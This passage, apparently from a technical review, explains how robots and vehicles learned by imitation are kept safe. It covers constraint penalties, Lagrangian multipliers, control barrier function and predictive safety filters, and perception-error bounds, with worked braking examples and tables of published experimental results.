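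*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a version of Kim and colleagues' game to decide which states are unsafe. Instead of a reward, the method needs a reference controller that does the task without regard to safety. It attributes any difference between the expert's behavior and this controller's to safety. Yang and Sibai then train a barrier function on the resulting labels, without a proof, and use it to correct the reference controller. The table compares the share of runs that entered the failure set under their method, with true labels, and under ROCBF, a later version of Robey and colleagues' method.

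| Task | Labels from inferred constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 69.3% |
| Drone avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 75.0% |

The inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the first two systems and much worse for the drone. Training without the shortcut of trying out actions on a grid was slower but brought the drone's rate down to 9.3%. ROCBF has a zero in the first row, but its robot reached the goal in only 10% of runs.

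The demonstrations in these tests came from programs that corrected a reference controller for safety, which favoured the method because its assumption about the expert's reasons was largely true. If an expert departs from the reference controller for any other reason, the learned constraint will be too large. Even in these tests, the learned constraint for the first robot marked open floor far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the expert had never been there. Yang and Sibai also found that the results depend heavily on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe. They suggest choosing it by trial on validation data, but choosing it by collision rate requires already knowing what counts as a collision.

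*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) builds the barrier function into adversarial imitation by giving the discriminator the form of a barrier condition. The method needs recordings of the expert's states, but not its actions. During training, it treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner does as unsafe, even when the learner is driving well.

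They trained four policies in simulation and then ran each one 20 times on a small real car, with obstacles in new positions:

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10 | 0 |
| GAIL with barrier function | 0 | 1 |
| Imitation with a planner | 6 | 0 |
| Imitation with a planner and barrier function | 0 | 13 |

The barrier function removed the collisions in both cases, though 20 runs are too few to rule out occasional ones. But with GAIL, the car almost never reached the goal. The planner did much better, perhaps because it uses the barrier function directly to compare paths while it drives. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that their method can become too cautious when the demonstrations show only a few of the valid ways to do a task, because it suppresses safe behaviour that the expert rarely showed.

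## How can constraints be built into training?

If engineers can write a constraint down, they can put it directly into training instead of inferring it from demonstrations. They can apply a fixed penalty to violations, raise the penalty while violations continue, or replace each forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.

Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s and is 11.1 m from a wall, so it must brake at a steady rate of at least 4.5 m/s² to stop in time. The brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s², so the allowed range is 4.5 to 5 m/s². The demonstrator carelessly braked at 4 m/s², below that range.

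### A fixed penalty

The simplest method adds a penalty to the imitation loss L:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+w\,\Phi(\theta)$$

Φ is half the average squared distance between the network's actions and the nearest allowed ones, and w is a weight that the engineers choose. If the network brakes at a, somewhere below 4.5, the total for this one state is

$$\tfrac12(a-4)^2+\tfrac{w}{2}(4.5-a)^2$$

This is lowest when the braking falls short of the limit by 0.5/(1 + w):

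| Weight w | Braking learned (m/s²) | Shortfall (m/s²) | Speed at the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 4.45 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 4.495 | 0.005 | 0.3 |

No finite penalty weight w closes the gap. At 4.5, the squared penalty and its slope are both zero, but the imitation loss still decreases toward 4, so training moves the network back below the limit. Cao and Borrelli prove that, wherever training settles, the remaining distance from the allowed set equals the size of the imitation loss's gradient divided by w. The gap appears only if the constraint is active, meaning that the imitation loss pushes the network toward violating it. If the demonstrator had braked at 4.7, the network could copy that with no penalty.

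Engineers can avoid this by training with a margin. If training requires braking of 4.6 and the penalty has a weight of 9, the network learns 4.54, which is enough. They can also make the penalty proportional to the violation instead of its square. Any weight above 0.5 then holds the braking at 4.5, though the sudden change in the penalty's slope at the limit can make training less smooth.

Raising the weight slows training, because a steeper loss needs smaller training steps. In the car example, a weight of 99 limits the step size to 0.02, so the imitation term can move the network only 2% of the way toward the demonstrator's action at each step. Cao and Borrelli tested different weights on a simple problem in which a network plans the acceleration of an object on a line. The object's position and speed had to stay within 15 units, and training used a stricter limit of 14. Without a penalty,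 58% of test episodes broke the limits. Weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 reduced this to 49%, 10% and 1%. But the plans learned with a weight of 1,000 were further from the best allowed plan than those learned with 100, because training had slowed down.

In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty method subtracts a fixed multiple of the total cost from the reward. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that this weight sets a trade-off between reward and cost, but the formula doesn't include the actual requirement, such as "at most five violations." Finding a weight that meets the requirement takes trial and error. In one of their examples, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding the weight took seven complete training runs.

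### A multiplier that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method keeps the limit ℓ in the formula and lets training find the weight, now called the multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\ell\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-\ell)\big)$$

$J_r$ is the policy's expected reward, $J_c$ is its expected cost, and α sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. λ rises while the cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for violations, and falls once the cost is below it.

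An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two policies, a fast one with reward 90 and cost 12, and a cautious one with reward 70 and cost 5. The cost limit is 8. If training always switches to the policy with the higher score, defined as reward minus λ times cost, and each round changes λ by α = 0.1 times the amount over or under the limit, it never settles on one policy. At λ = 0 it picks the fast policy, which is 4 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.4 per round. Once λ passes 2.86, the cautious policy scores higher. That policy is 3 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.3 per round until the fast policy scores higher again. Over many rounds, the fast policy is in use three-sevenths of the time, and the average cost is exactly 8. But whenever the engineers stop training, they get either a policy that exceeds the limit or one that is more cautious than it needs to be.

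If a third policy has reward 75 and cost 8, it is the best single policy within the limit, but no value of λ gives it the highest score. At λ = 2.86, for example, it scores 52 and the other two score 56. Ramirez and colleagues give a similar example with a continuous range of choices, where no fixed weight finds the best allowed one. The Lagrangian method did find it, provided they damped the multiplier's movements.

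Real policies change gradually, but multipliers still oscillate, and *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists this among the method's known weaknesses. *Physical AI* reports that in Safety Gym, Lagrangian methods kept to the cost limit more consistently than constrained policy optimisation, another standard algorithm. Neither approach guarantees that any particular run is safe.

The method extends easily to several constraints. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) trains a robot to follow one person through a crowd, with separate costs for losing the person, getting too close to other people and getting too close to obstacles. Engineers can then tighten the limit on one cost without changing the others.

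### Projecting actions onto the allowed set

Projection replaces a forbidden action u with the nearest allowed one:

$$\Pi_{C(s)}(u)=\arg\min_{u'\in C(s)}\lVert u'-u\rVert^2$$

C(s) is the set of allowed actions in state s. For the car, a proposed braking of 4 becomes 4.5, and a proposed 4.7 stays as it is.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes between treating the projection as part of the policy and treating it as part of the environment during training. In both cases, the car never carries out a forbidden action during training if C(s) is correct. But the network may learn little from the correction, because proposals of 1 m/s² and 4.4 m/s² both become 4.5 m/s² and lead to the same outcome, even though 4.4 was closer. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem with gradients, which cannot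 pass through the projection in the direction of the correction. A network trained this way can keep proposing unsafe actions, and is safe only while the projection stays in place.

Cao and Borrelli instead use the projected action as a training target, so that the network itself learns to propose allowed actions.

### The racing experiment

Cao and Borrelli's racing expert, which broke the track limits in 31 of 120 episodes, used model predictive contouring control, a method that balances progress along the track against distance from a reference path. Networks learned from it as follows:

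1. The car drives, and the expert labels the states it reaches, as in DAgger. The expert's share of the control shrinks by 1% per epoch (round of training), to about 5% after 300 epochs.
2. The network takes one ordinary imitation step toward the expert's actions.
3. The network takes between one and eight safety steps, with more of them later in training. In each one, a safety filter finds the nearest allowed action to the network's current output in 16 states, and the network moves toward those actions.

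The filter tries 57 actions around the proposed one. It accepts an action if the car could then stay on the track for the next 15 steps by braking and steering toward the centreline. With eight safety steps, the filter tries up to about 7,300 candidate actions for every imitation step, which adds a lot of computation to training.

In testing, the network drove without the filter. The penalty and interleaved rows use a safety weight of 10. In the interleaved method, this weight scales the safety steps.

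| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Imitation loss plus penalty | 149 of 720 (20.7%) | 5.209 s |
| The same, with as many safety updates as interleaving | 41 of 720 (5.7%) | 5.192 s |
| Multiplier that ended near 19 | 46 of 360 (12.8%) | 5.178 s |
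| Interleaved imitation and safety steps | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

The interleaved networks were far safer than the expert they learned from and as quick as the plain clones. Four of the six had no violations in 120 episodes each, and the other two had five and two. If the starting positions are a fair sample, the true violation rate of each of the four networks without violations could still be as high as 2.5%, by the 3/N rule.

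The filtered expert never broke the limits, but networks trained to copy it did. When the filter changes an action, it picks the nearest safe one, which tends to be at the edge of the allowed range. In the car example, the filter would change the label from 4 to 4.5. A network that copies 4.5 with errors of 0.1 in either direction brakes too weakly about half the time. Unlike squared error, a safety step corrects only errors on the unsafe side. It also needs no expert label, so half the states in each safety step came from a fixed bank without demonstrations.

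Recalculating the filter's targets after every safety step matters. When the targets stayed fixed for the whole block of steps, the networks violated the limits in 44 of 720 episodes. A network may be unable to hit many fixed targets exactly, but with updated targets it only has to get inside the allowed range.

With the penalty method, violations fell from 9.7% of episodes at a weight of 0.01 to 5.8% at 0.1, then rose to 11.7% at 1 and 20.7% at 10. This doesn't contradict the finite-penalty result, which describes only where the combined loss settles on the training states. Training may not get that far, and the car also reaches other states. When Cao and Borrelli used the smaller training steps that the theory requires for a large weight, the networks barely learned to drive and broke the limits in 271 of 360 episodes. Using a multiplier to set the weight didn't solve the problem either.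 Luck also played a part, since the six networks trained with a weight of 10 had between 8 and 73 violating episodes out of 120.

Interleaving works only if its weight is large enough. At weights of 1 or less, it led to violations in 12.7% of episodes, compared with 9.1% for the penalty method at the same weights. At weights of 10 and 100, its violation rate was 1.2%. The two methods also used different optimisers for the safety part, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

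### Where the gain came from

The safety steps seem to work mostly by changing the driving data that a run collects, rather than by correcting the final network's actions. Cao and Borrelli took the data from an interleaved run and trained new networks on it from scratch, using ordinary cloning and no safety steps. These networks broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 9 of 360 for the corresponding interleaved networks and 110 of 360 for networks trained the same way on data from a plain cloning run.

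So most of the benefit was already in the data. The safety steps changed how the car drove during data collection, which changed the states that the expert labelled, and networks trained on those labels drove more safely. This fits the evidence from DAgger and disturbance injection that the states in the training set matter. Cao and Borrelli did not repeat the test with data from the penalty runs, so the test doesn't show whether worse data also explains why those networks were less safe.

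Their theory describes a different mechanism. It proves that interleaving brings the network's actions into the allowed set if each safety step moves them mainly toward that set. This condition fails in racing. The filter would have changed only 6% to 7.5% of the actions it checked, but all states share the same network parameters, so a correction in one state also alters the actions in others. Between 88% and 95% of the squared change from each block of safety steps occurred in states that needed no correction. The proof also assumes that the allowed actions form a convex set, which they don't here.

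Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the training states, so Cao and Borrelli call a run-time filter a sensible fallback. Training itself was also unsafe, since nearly every test episode before epoch 90 broke the limits under every method.

### Learning the safe set from failed laps

The racing filter needs a model of the car and a way to check whether an action is safe. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, learn both from driving data that includes failures. One network predicts the next state, and another estimates the probability p that this state is in the safe set. The policy then minimises

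$$\lVert \pi_\theta(y)-a_E\rVert^2-w\log p$$

where y is what the policy observes, such as a camera image, and $a_E$ is the expert's action. With w = 1, the second term adds 0.01 when p is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The term still has a slope when the next state is probably safe, so it can push the car further from the edge, which a squared-distance penalty does not do once an action is allowed.

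The labels for p come from the outcome of each run. Every state in a successful run must be safe, because the car went on to finish. States in a failed run are harder to label, since a car can drive well for most of a lap before it crashes. The method discards failed-run states surrounded by known safe states and labels the rest unsafe.

In a CARLA-based racing simulation, a policy given only camera images and the car's speed and turning rate completed 50 laps in a row within 80 epochs of training. A policy trained by DAgger without the safety term never completed more than 10. The safer policy averaged 5.67 seconds a lap, compared with the expert's 4.81. All the tests began from the same starting point, and the researchers stopped training when performance peaked, so the 50 laps are a best case. They also expect the policy to perform worse on a real car.

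### Training robots with an explicit cost

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took such a model that had been trained only by imitation and trained it further in simulated homes. The robot had to find objects, pick them up or fetch them from another room. It received a cost of 1 for each violation, such as getting stuck in a corner, knocking over fragile items or touching a hot stove.

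| Training | Find: success | Find: cost per run | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the task | 82.2% | 12.4 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| The same, with a multiplier | 86.5% | 1.9 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning on the task alone made the robot much better at fetching things but also tripled the damage. The multiplier reduced the cost by more than 80% on both tasks without lowering success. Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalties, but none that met the cost limit succeeded as often as the multiplier.

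An average of eight violations per fetch is still a lot for a robot in someone's kitchen. The cost limit was 20% of what the robot trained only on the task had incurred, so it was loosest for the tasks where that robot had incurred the highest cost.

The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. Using the same multiplier method in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards raised the cost on the search task from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly above the fixed-penalty result. As in the racing study, a constraint had less effect when the learner rarely encountered the situations it was meant for.

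Tayal and Nambi separate the task from safety in a way that resembles interleaving. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In states where it can, the policy learns only from the task reward, and elsewhere it learns only to get back to safety. For a simulated wheeled robot in a cluttered room, this policy reached the goal without a violation in 54% of runs, compared with 33% for a policy that used the same safety estimate as a penalty with an adjustable multiplier. The better policy still averaged a cost of 6.9 per run.

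A robot arm can't collide with things thousands of times to learn what to avoid. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the policy inside a learned video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action. The starting policy, cloned from collision-free demonstrations, touched an obstacle in 36% of simulated test episodes. After training with a multiplier, that fell to 27%. The policy's predicted cost was 0.10, below the limit of 0.20, but that cost is only the model's estimate. With obstacles in new positions, the trained policy did no better than *SafeVLA*.

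The difference was larger on real robot arms, where each policy had ten trials on each of five tasks. The clone completed the task without touching the obstacle in 5 of 50 trials, and the constrained policy did so in 35. In its other 15 trials, the constrained policy completed the task but touched the obstacle three times, and did not complete the task 12 times.

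## What can a safety filter guarantee while the system runs?

Even the best training method in the racing experiment left violations in 7 of 720 episodes. A *safety filter* keeps applying the projection while the vehicle drives. It checks each action just before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The filter needs only the proposed action, so engineers can attach the same filter to a neural network or a hand-written program.

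### The barrier condition

A filter needs a measure of how much room is left. For a car at distance d from a wall, moving at speed v with maximum braking a = 5 m/s², a natural choice is

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This is the distance that would remain if the driver braked fully from now on. It is zero or positive in the safe set and negative in the backward reachable tube.

A *control barrier function* is a function h of this kind for which, at every state in the safe set, some available action satisfies

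$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

The decay rate α limits how fast the car's margin may shrink. With α = 1 per second, the margin may shrink at most at 20 m/s when it is 20 m, at 2 m/s when it is 2 m, and not at all when it is zero. If the condition holds at all times, h is never less than its starting value times $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative. Control engineers call this property *forward invariance*, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it.

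In the example, an acceleration u changes h at the rate −v(1 + u/a). Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

$$u\le a\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\Big)$$

At 10 m/s with α = 1, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | any acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | no acceleration |
| 12 m | 2 m | only braking of at least 4 m/s² |
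| 10 m | 0 m | only full braking |

To find the nearest permitted action, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\;(u-u_{\text{proposed}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,\quad -5\le u\le 5$$

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is the standard source for this kind of filter. With one action and one wall, the solution is the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit. If the system also steers and must avoid several obstacles, each obstacle adds a constraint, but a computer can still solve the program within milliseconds.

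The copy that braked at 4.0 m/s² from 12 m hit the wall at 2 m/s. With this filter, the copy's first braking action is just strong enough to be allowed. The filter then gradually raises the braking to about 4.4 m/s², and the car stops about 20 cm short of the wall.

The proof works for any positive α, but α affects how the car drives. With α = 10, the car could still accelerate fully at 12 m and would have to brake very suddenly soon afterwards, whereas with α = 0.5 it would have to stop accelerating at 30 m.

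The barrier function has to account for the stopping distance in advance, so distance alone would not work. At 8 m and 10 m/s, the condition for h = d would require a speed of 8 m/s or less, and braking cannot reduce the speed instantly. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems, which include most robots.

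### Computing the safe set, or planning a way out

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set, so an engineer doesn't have to find a formula for it. It gives each state a value that measures how close the system will come to failure in the worst case. Ciftci and colleagues used the same value to choose their disturbances. Qadri and colleagues point out that the method finds the smallest possible unsafe set, and therefore the largest possible safe set.

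The computation usually runs on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the example of the car and the wall, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 points. A system with six state variables needs a trillion, so the method becomes impractical at about that size.

For the car, the formula for h gives the largest safe set. A barrier function found by hand usually covers only part of that set. For instance, an engineer who assumed braking of 4 m/s² would also have a valid barrier function, but it would exclude the state at 12 m and 10 m/s, from which the car can stop.

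Once the grid is complete, looking up a value is quick. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that Hamilton–Jacobi filters typically act only near the boundary of the safe set. The car would therefore keep its speed until 10 m and then brake fully. Engineers can get a gentler response by using the computed value as h in the barrier condition.

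A *predictive safety filter* works without computing the safe set. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes one that keeps updating a backup policy while the system runs. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and brings the system to a state that is easy to keep safe, such as a standstill.

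Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds and the controller proposes to hold a speed of 10 m/s. If the car is 12 m from the wall, it would be 11 m away after one step and could still stop a metre short, so the filter accepts the proposal. At 10.5 m, holding the speed would leave 9.5 m, which is not enough to stop. The filter therefore brakes at about 2.5 m/s² for this step, which leaves just enough room to stop with full braking afterwards. If the model is right, full braking will still be safe at the next step, so the filter always has at least one safe option.

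The plan must be long enough to reach its required end state. Stopping from 10 m/s takes two seconds, so if the filter planned only one second ahead and the plan had to end at a standstill, it would find no valid plan even 100 m from the wall.

| Filter | Safe set it uses | Where the heavy work is | If the controller holds 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function, α = 1 | usually part of the largest one | finding h | intervenes from 20 m, requires braking of 4 m/s² at 12 m |
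| Hamilton–Jacobi | the largest one, apart from grid errors | computing the grid in advance | brakes fully from 10 m |
| Predictive | all states with a backup plan of the allowed length | planning at every step | intervenes just under 11 m |

### Conditions of the guarantee

All three kinds of filter come with a proof that the system never leaves the safe set. The proofs assume a correct model or a known bound on its errors, a known state, a correctly stated constraint, a safe starting state and enough power to carry out the corrections.

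The filter's model is wrong on a wet road that halves the car's maximum braking to 2.5 m/s². At 12 m from the wall the filter commands braking of 4 m/s², but the car slows at only 2.5 m/s² and hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. Engineers can put the lower figure into h, but then the car has to be braking fully by 20 m on dry roads too.

Small errors have a limited effect on safety. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the system stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe set. If errors use up the margin at most 0.5 m/s faster than the model predicts and α is 1 per second, h can't fall below −0.5 m. Treating the wall as half a metre closer then compensates for the errors, provided that the brakes have some power in reserve.

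Predictive filters can also fail when the system deviates slightly from its model, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions*. They add another planning problem, which always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Applying that solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

The barrier proof also assumes that the filter updates its action continuously. When the car is 30 m from the wall, the filter permits full acceleration. If the computer held that action for one second, the car would be moving at 15 m/s with 17.5 m left, and it would need 22.5 m to stop.

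A filter cannot keep a car safe if it starts in the tube. At 8 m and 10 m/s, the condition requires braking at 6 m/s², but the car can only brake at 5 m/s². For safe starts, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) rules out this problem by definition. It counts h as a barrier function only if, at every state, some action within the motors' limits satisfies the condition.

That definition covers one constraint at a time, but two constraints can conflict. A wall ahead might require braking of at least 4 m/s² while a truck close behind requires at most 3 m/s². The quadratic program may then have no solution, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems, they derive tests that show in advance where a solution exists. Otherwise, engineers have to decide what the system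 does when the filter finds no solution.

A constraint can be mathematically correct and still leave out a hazard. A filter that only prevents collisions with a wall doesn't protect a cyclist, and a filter that constrains only a robot's gripper doesn't stop its elbow from knocking over a glass.

### Obstacles that a camera has to find

So far we have assumed that the filter receives the wall's exact position. Suppose a camera places the wall at 14 m when it is really at 12 m. The filter computes a margin of 4 m and allows braking at 3 m/s² when 4 m/s² is needed. If the error persists, the filter only keeps the car from passing a point 2 m beyond the real wall. Speed errors have a similar effect. If the car's speed is measured as 9 m/s when it is really 10 m/s, its stopping distance is underestimated by 1.9 m.

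In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built the measurement error into the barrier condition and tested this on a simulated Segway. In the wall example, an engineer who knows that the distance error is at most 2 m can subtract 2 m from every measurement. The camera's 14 m then becomes 12 m, and the filter requires the correct 4 m/s². But when the camera is right, the car brakes earlier than necessary.

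A neural network that estimates distances doesn't come with an error bound, but a statistical method called *conformal prediction* can derive one from test data. Engineers take 99 measurements of known distances and sort them by how much the camera overestimated. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m. If the next measurement comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no more than 0.8 m. Subtracting 0.8 m at 12 m leaves a margin of 1.2 m, and the filter requires braking of 4.4 m/s².

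*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this in space, enlarging the ellipsoids that represent detected obstacles. This does not help with obstacles that the detector missed. The guarantee is also statistical, so with ten measurements a second and a 5% failure rate, the bound fails once every two seconds on average.

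Measurements taken during a drive also break the assumption that any order of the data is equally likely, because consecutive images are closely related and the filter changes which states come next. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust their filter's margin during the run. The filter estimates the Hamilton–Jacobi value of each proposed action with a network that learned these values from images. It hands control to a learned backup policy when that value minus the margin is too low.

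After each step, the filter checks the earlier estimate against the next image and counts an error if the estimate was too optimistic by more than the margin. With a target error rate of 20%, each error lowers the tolerated error rate by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and any other estimate raises the tolerated rate by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one estimate in five is an error. With these settings, the error rate over 1,000 steps is certain to be within 1.7 percentage points of the target, even if conditions change.

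Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It compares the network's estimates with the same network's later estimates, so a network that rated every image as perfectly safe would make no errors at all. They tested the filter on a car-like robot in Safety-Gymnasium that had to reach goals using only camera images. The averages are over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Policy | Steps the network rated unsafe | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
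|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed margin | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive margin, 20% target | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive margin, 10% target | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter looks much safer than the fixed one and reaches about as many goals at the 20% target, so Huriot and colleagues consider the trade-off positive. But both filters reach about 80% fewer goals than the system does without a filter. The safety figures are also based on the network's own ratings, not collision counts.

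### A corrected policy in unfamiliar states

A filter can make covariate shift worse. Each correction moves the robot away from where the policy was steering it, and may put it in a situation unlike any in the demonstrations. Cao and Borrelli note that an unsafe policy can trigger frequent or large corrections, so that the vehicle drifts far from the intended behaviour while the filter stays active.

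A robot can also get stuck. Suppose it can move in any direction and is heading straight for a goal directly behind a pillar. The barrier condition limits its speed toward the pillar, and the proposed motion has no sideways part, so the nearest safe action is to slow down. The robot ends up standing still in front of the pillar, safe but short of its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with cases in which the system circles forever.

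Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, 2025) measured how safety filters affect diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise. In three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table, a robot arm succeeded in 70% of runs without a filter but only 4% with a barrier-function filter.

Their own filter never changes the arm's path, only its speed. It works as follows:

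1. The filter turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth path.
2. It computes everywhere the arm could be if it followed the path briefly and then stopped.
3. It computes everywhere a nearby person could be in that time, given limits on how fast people move.
4. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm continues. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

For tasks that involve touching someone, overlap is allowed if the arm is moving gently enough. For a fork approaching a face, the limit was 0.001 joules, enough energy to lift a one-gram weight by about 10 cm. The policy's inputs are images and joint angles, not speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't make them unfamiliar.

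This filter kept average success in the simulated tasks at 69% when it allowed no contact and 72% when it allowed gentle contact. On a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space, the policy succeeded in 77% of 30 runs without a filter, 43% with the barrier-function filter and 80% with the speed filter. Across all the real tasks, the unfiltered policies broke the safety rule in 56% of time steps, and the speed filter removed every violation. A violation means that contact was possible at more than the permitted energy, so these figures don't count actual impacts.

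The proof assumes limits on measurement errors, on how closely the arm follows its path, and on how fast people and objects can move. The speed filter also cannot steer the arm around a stationary object. If a box is on the path, the arm stops in front of it, and Römer and colleagues leave replanning for such cases to future work.

### Filters for robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are often too expensive to retrain for each new hazard. *VLSA* (2025) adds a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to such a model. The filter represents the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids and keeps them apart. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides the filter with the model's attention, a record of which parts of the image influenced its output.

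Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extends AEGIS to the wrist and forearm and tracks the hazard as it moves. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it and a depth camera measures its shape. The filter then follows its position in the video every quarter of a second. These are averages over six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard:

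| Filter | Hazard disturbed | Robot touched the hazard | Task completed | Completed without disturbing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 53.9% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 13.2% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

"Disturbed" includes any push of more than about a millimetre. The filter more than halved collisions with almost no drop in completed tasks. But in separate tests with stationary hazards, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed to finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Agarwal suggests that the policy can't respond to the filter's corrections until it plans its next batch of actions, which makes recovery harder.

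One experiment tested how much perception errors contribute to collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved furthest from its starting point, the arm disturbed it in 46.0% of runs without a filter and 22.4% with one. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered this only to 18.4%, so most of the remaining collisions had causes other than perception errors. The filter ignores the hazard's speed when it calculates a correction, only approximates how the forearm moves when the gripper does, and does not guard the elbow or upper arm. If the quadratic program has no solution, the arm carries out the original, unfiltered action. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

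Perception can still fail completely. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model named the wrong object as the hazard, so the filter guarded against that object instead. On a real arm, the filter reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 runs to 3, but completed tasks also fell from 13 to 11.

### A filter that protects the task

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. Its "execution guarantee" is that a policy will succeed at its highest rate as long as the robot stays in a certain region. The definition does not include collisions.

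The region contains the positions from which the robot's camera can see the goal and the policy can recognise it. A computer tests recognition by rendering the view from each candidate position and comparing it with the demonstrations. While the robot works, a quadratic program corrects any action that would take it out of the region.

On a real arm that sorted candy, this raised one diffusion policy's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%. With unfamiliar starting positions, pushes during the task and new objects on the table, the success rate rose from 42% to 84%. These corrections move the robot back toward familiar views, which may explain why they help the policy instead of disrupting it. Ahmed and colleagues report only success rates, so the arm could have hit other things along the way.

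The guarantee is also weaker than its name suggests. The invariance argument only covers keeping the robot in the region. It is an assumption that staying there leads to success and that no new obstacles appear in front of the goal. The region is supposed to end where h becomes negative, but the published formula defines h as the product of two scores between 0 and 1, so h can never be negative without some further threshold.

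### Passing the guarantee on to a copy

A filter needs to know the state, but a network may have only a camera image. In *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) ask when a network can copy a filtered expert and be safe without its own filter. Their expert is more cautious than Cao and Borrelli's filtered racing expert, so its actions satisfy the barrier condition with a margin.

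They also collect demonstrations all along the boundary of the safe set. To escape, a system has to cross the boundary, and wherever it does so, there is a nearby example of how to turn back. Small errors may still compound inside the set, where they do no harm. With a decay rate of 1, the theorem guarantees that

$$h\;\ge\;-\frac{(Lr+M)^2}{2\varphi}$$

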